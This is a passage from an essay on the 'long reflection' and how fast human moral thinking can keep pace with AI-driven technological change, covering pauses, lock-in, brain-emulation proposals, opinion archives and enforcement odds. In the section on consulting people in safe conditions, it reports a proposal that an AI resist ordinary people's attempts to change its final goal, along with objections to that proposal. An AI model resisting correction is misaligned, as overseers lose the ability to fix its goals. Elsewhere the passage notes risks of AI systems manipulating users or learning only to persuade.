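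Economic growth makes the enforcement problem harder. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, calculate that an economy growing by 3% a year would be roughly 360 times as large after 200 years. Because that much growth would transform society, they conclude that a 200-year pause would have to block even modest growth. They also consider two other readings of the proposal. Perhaps democratic debate and markets already are a long reflection, in which case it is unclear what the proposal's supporters want to add. Or people could ask a superintelligent AI to do millions of years' worth of thinking in an hour. Letting the AI impose its conclusions would be illiberal, but it might not convince many people if it could only argue for them. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments suggest that an AI might convince more people than Goldstein and Salib expect, at least for a while, but convincing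 people would not show that its conclusions were right.

Both sides are worried about lock-in. *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) lists among the long-term dangers that particular values, institutions and distributions of power could become fixed. Goldstein and Salib reply that earlier work on lock-in assumes a single institution with unchallenged military and economic power. They argue that no such institution has ever existed, and that elections, separated powers and individual rights help to prevent one. If they are right, a body strong enough to enforce a long reflection would be dangerous for the same reason that lock-in is. Ord's minimal rules would be safer in this respect, but would leave most ordinary change alone.

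The pause might even make people worse at thinking. Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, argues that war, trade and engineering reward people who understand the world and punish those who don't. Without these pressures, ideas might spread because they are fun to believe or help people gain status. If the economy stopped growing, people could become richer only at someone else's expense, so they would have more reason to use moral arguments against each other. Larks would rather have people reflect while the economy grows and people settle space.

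Larks relies mostly on analogies, such as Japan's long isolation under the shoguns, and accepts that a ban on growth is only one reading of the proposal. Competition is also a poor test of some moral beliefs. States whose cannons explode do badly against their rivals, but many slave-owning states competed successfully for centuries. Larks replies that practical work teaches habits of careful reasoning, which people can apply to morality.

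Lukas Gloor raised a subtler problem in a comment on the essay. People often build their moral identity around an urgent cause. During a long reflection, urgent problems would already be solved or on hold, so people might form different values than they would in a crisis. Gloor doesn't say that these values would be worse. But if they would be different, whoever designs the reflection has to decide how comfortable to make it, and that decision would influence which values people form.

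Gloor, in an article that MichaelA also quotes, criticized the strategy of keeping options open so that wiser descendants can choose. He argued that it works best if careful and compassionate people end up in charge, but that such people would probably have avoided most bad outcomes anyway. He was more worried that society would pass a point of no return by accident before they had control.

### Getting faster at moral questions

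If people can't slow technology much, they could try to speed up moral thinking. Dai feared that AI would do the opposite. Even an AI that served its users faithfully might speed up progress in fields where people can easily check answers, and leave moral philosophy behind.

Dai compared the difference to the polynomial hierarchy, a ranking of problems in computer science. A completed sudoku is easy to check, even if it took hours to solve. A claim that a lock is secure is harder to check, because somebody has to consider every possible attack. Dai worried that moral philosophy might be much higher in the ranking or outside it, or that nobody would know how to state its problems in a form that AI could work on.

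When a reader asked what harm this could do, Dai imagined a world without nuclear weapons in which somebody builds an obedient AI, superb at designing them but only slightly better than people at everything else. Everyone might prefer that nobody invented such weapons, but if several countries had the AI, they would probably get the weapons sooner. The reader thought an AI trying to serve its users would soon acquire whatever other skills they needed, and Dai accepted that as one possible solution.

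AI could also speed up moral thinking and still leave people further behind. If it made new questions arise ten times as often and halved the time people took to settle them, the average number of open questions in the earlier example would rise from 3 to 15.

Recent work leaves open how far AI's wisdom will lag behind its technical skill. *Can AI do philosophy?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, says superintelligent AI might be good at philosophy by default. It also describes a future in which upgraded versions of today's models make wise decisions without solving every philosophical problem, and it recommends work to make AI better at philosophy. In Forethought's 2026 interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai was still discussing whether the wisdom of leading AI systems must lag dangerously behind their skill at coding and science.

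Training is a large part of the difficulty. Developers can reward correct answers in mathematics, but if they reward moral arguments that raters find convincing, the model may learn only to persuade.

Some moral reasoning is easier to check, such as arguments about whether a set of principles is consistent. For example, many people might accept three principles: every mind gets an equal vote, anyone may copy herself at her own expense, and nobody should be able to buy votes for her own side. An AI could show that these conflict, because a rich voter could pay for a million copies who agree with her. It could also list ways to resolve the conflict. Goldstein and Salib suggest several for the closely related problem of AI voters, such as denying the vote to AIs built to do one person's bidding, capping the AIs' total share of the vote, or limiting how fast they reproduce. Each of these compromises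 one principle, and proving that the principles conflict doesn't show which one people should compromise.

Goldstein and Salib would put many of these rules in a constitution, so that an ordinary majority couldn't change them. That would stop large numbers of new AI voters from abolishing the limits on how many of them there can be. It would also make the rules harder for people to change, though they might regret them after living with AI voters for a generation.

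In the discussion of Dai's ideas, Christiano suggested less direct ways to help people keep up. Researchers could study what distorts people's values, and companies could choose default settings that make manipulation less likely. He expected that AI would eventually do most of the research, but thought a lot of damage could happen before then.

To find out whether any of this speeds up moral adjustment, researchers would have to measure how settled people's views become, rather than how many people change their minds. Approval of the semi-sentient bears was 70% in one group and 40% in the other, depending on which questions came first. Suppose both groups discuss the bears for a month with help from an AI. If their approval rates end up 5 points apart and are still that close six months later, people's views are probably more settled than before. But the AI could also have talked both groups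 into the same mistake, so the researchers would need to compare them with groups that used a different AI, or none.

### Consulting people in safe conditions

Dai also proposed a way to protect the people whose judgement an AI relies on. He imagined a group of brain emulations living in a familiar and supportive virtual world, with company and nobody trying to manipulate them. The AI's final goal would be whatever they would conclude after reflecting for as long as they needed. Simulating them would take too much computing power at first, so the AI would begin by learning from ordinary people, whose views would be the best available evidence of what the group would conclude. If ordinary people's values later became corrupted, the AI might by then be powerful enough to work out the group's conclusions without relying on that evidence.

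The proposal puts the final standard outside the AI's influence, which directly addresses the problem of an AI changing the preferences it learns from. But ordinary people lose much of their control. Dai said that the AI should resist their attempts to change its final goal, since they might become corrupted in ways it couldn't detect. That conflicts with Shah's hope of updating AI as people change, which requires an AI that does not resist. If the developers designed the virtual world badly, people outside it might be unable to correct the mistake.

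Shah objected that he would often trust people in a situation more than people thinking about it from a safe distance. His example was the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who considered waterboarding an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners until he underwent it himself. Christiano and Dai answered that the protected people could choose any experience they thought they needed, once they were ready for it. Shah then withdrew the objection.

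Another reader pointed out that the AI would be working from predictions about these people. If the predictions were inaccurate, the simulated people's judgement could be worse than real people's. Christiano mentioned other worries, including that the simulated people might guess they were in a simulation and behave differently, or look after their own interests instead of those of the people outside.

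The same proposals drew the objection that gut feeling is safer than reflection. This seems especially relevant to people who would reflect for centuries and rarely have to act on their conclusions. One reason, suggested by Gloor's comment on Larks's essay, is that competition may stop people from adopting values they couldn't live by in ordinary circumstances, so their values might become more extreme without it. Gloor also says that loneliness, the order in which people hear arguments, and subtle pressure from AI assistants could distort such a group's conclusions.

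Researchers could try a crude version with living volunteers. They could choose half of a large group at random to avoid AI companions and chatbots for several years, then compare the two halves' values. This would help measure AI's influence, but the people who avoided AI would know less about living with it, so their views wouldn't automatically be better.

### Records that nobody can make later

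A dated archive of people's views would be cheaper than a protected group and could serve some of the same purposes. It would let a later learner see what people thought before a technology arrived, which those people may not remember accurately.

It could also reveal changes that are too small to notice from one year to the next. Suppose a rule forbids AI companions from discouraging other friendships, and support for it falls by 3 percentage points a year, from 80% to 20% over twenty years. In yearly surveys of 1,000 people, a fall of 3 points could easily be sampling error. The public might also find each year's change reasonable. Only someone who compares the first survey with the last will see that most people have abandoned the rule.

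Such a comparison wouldn't show whether people had been right to abandon it. They might have learned that companions don't harm friendships, or companions might have talked them out of caring. An archive would be more useful if it also recorded people's reasons, what they believed about the facts, how they hoped their values would change, and which AI systems they used. Researchers would need to ask the same people some questions several times, and let them answer that they have no view.

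Even a carefully kept archive from 2026 could not settle how to treat copied minds, just as hospital records from before the ventilator could not settle the definition of death. The archive would be better evidence about long-standing concerns, such as fairness and privacy, that people will bring to the new question.

AI-assisted writing can misrepresent its author's opinions, so a later learner will find it easier to use records that people make without AI help, or with a note of exactly what help they had.

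A government or a company might treat the archive as an authority instead of as evidence, and hold people to the values of the year it was made. But people can decide later how much weight to give the records. Nobody can go back and interview the public of 2026, so it makes sense to collect the records even before anyone knows how a learner should use them.

### The price of waiting

A delay would harm the people alive during it, even if it seems negligible in MacAskill's comparison with the length of the future. If a new treatment would save a million lives a year, postponing it for ten years would mean ten million more deaths. Stocker asks how anyone could expect 500 generations to give up their own interests for people more distant from them than the builders of the pyramids are. A delay is easier to justify if it applies only to one risky use of a technology. For example, a government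 could restrict AI companions that discourage friendships without delaying AI that helps to design medicines.

Competition makes even a worthwhile delay hard to maintain. If one of five equally large companies stops releasing new products and its customers go to the other four, people will encounter new technology almost as quickly as before. Stocker makes the same argument about countries or groups that could gain a lot by being first to explore the galaxy. Each has a reason to break an agreement to wait, and a stronger one if it expects another to break it first. He doubts that such an agreement could hold without authoritarian institutions.

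The longer an agreement to slow change has to last, the more likely it is that someone will break it. Suppose 20 countries agree to a pause, and each has a 1% chance of breaking it in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep to it is 82% for one year, 13% for ten years, and about two in a billion for a century. If inspections and penalties reduced each country's yearly chance of breaking it to 0.1%, the pause would have a 13% chance of lasting a century, but still almost no chance of lasting 10,000 years.

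Some technologies would also be harder to delay than others. One reader of Hanson's argument thought it unrealistic to fund research on Alzheimer's disease but forbid anything that would let people live past 120, because too many people would want the treatment. The same reader thought people could more easily delay technologies that are very expensive to develop and offer nobody a clear personal benefit. Settling other stars may be an example. AI companions are cheap and pleasant to use from the start, so they would probably be among the hardest technologies to delay.
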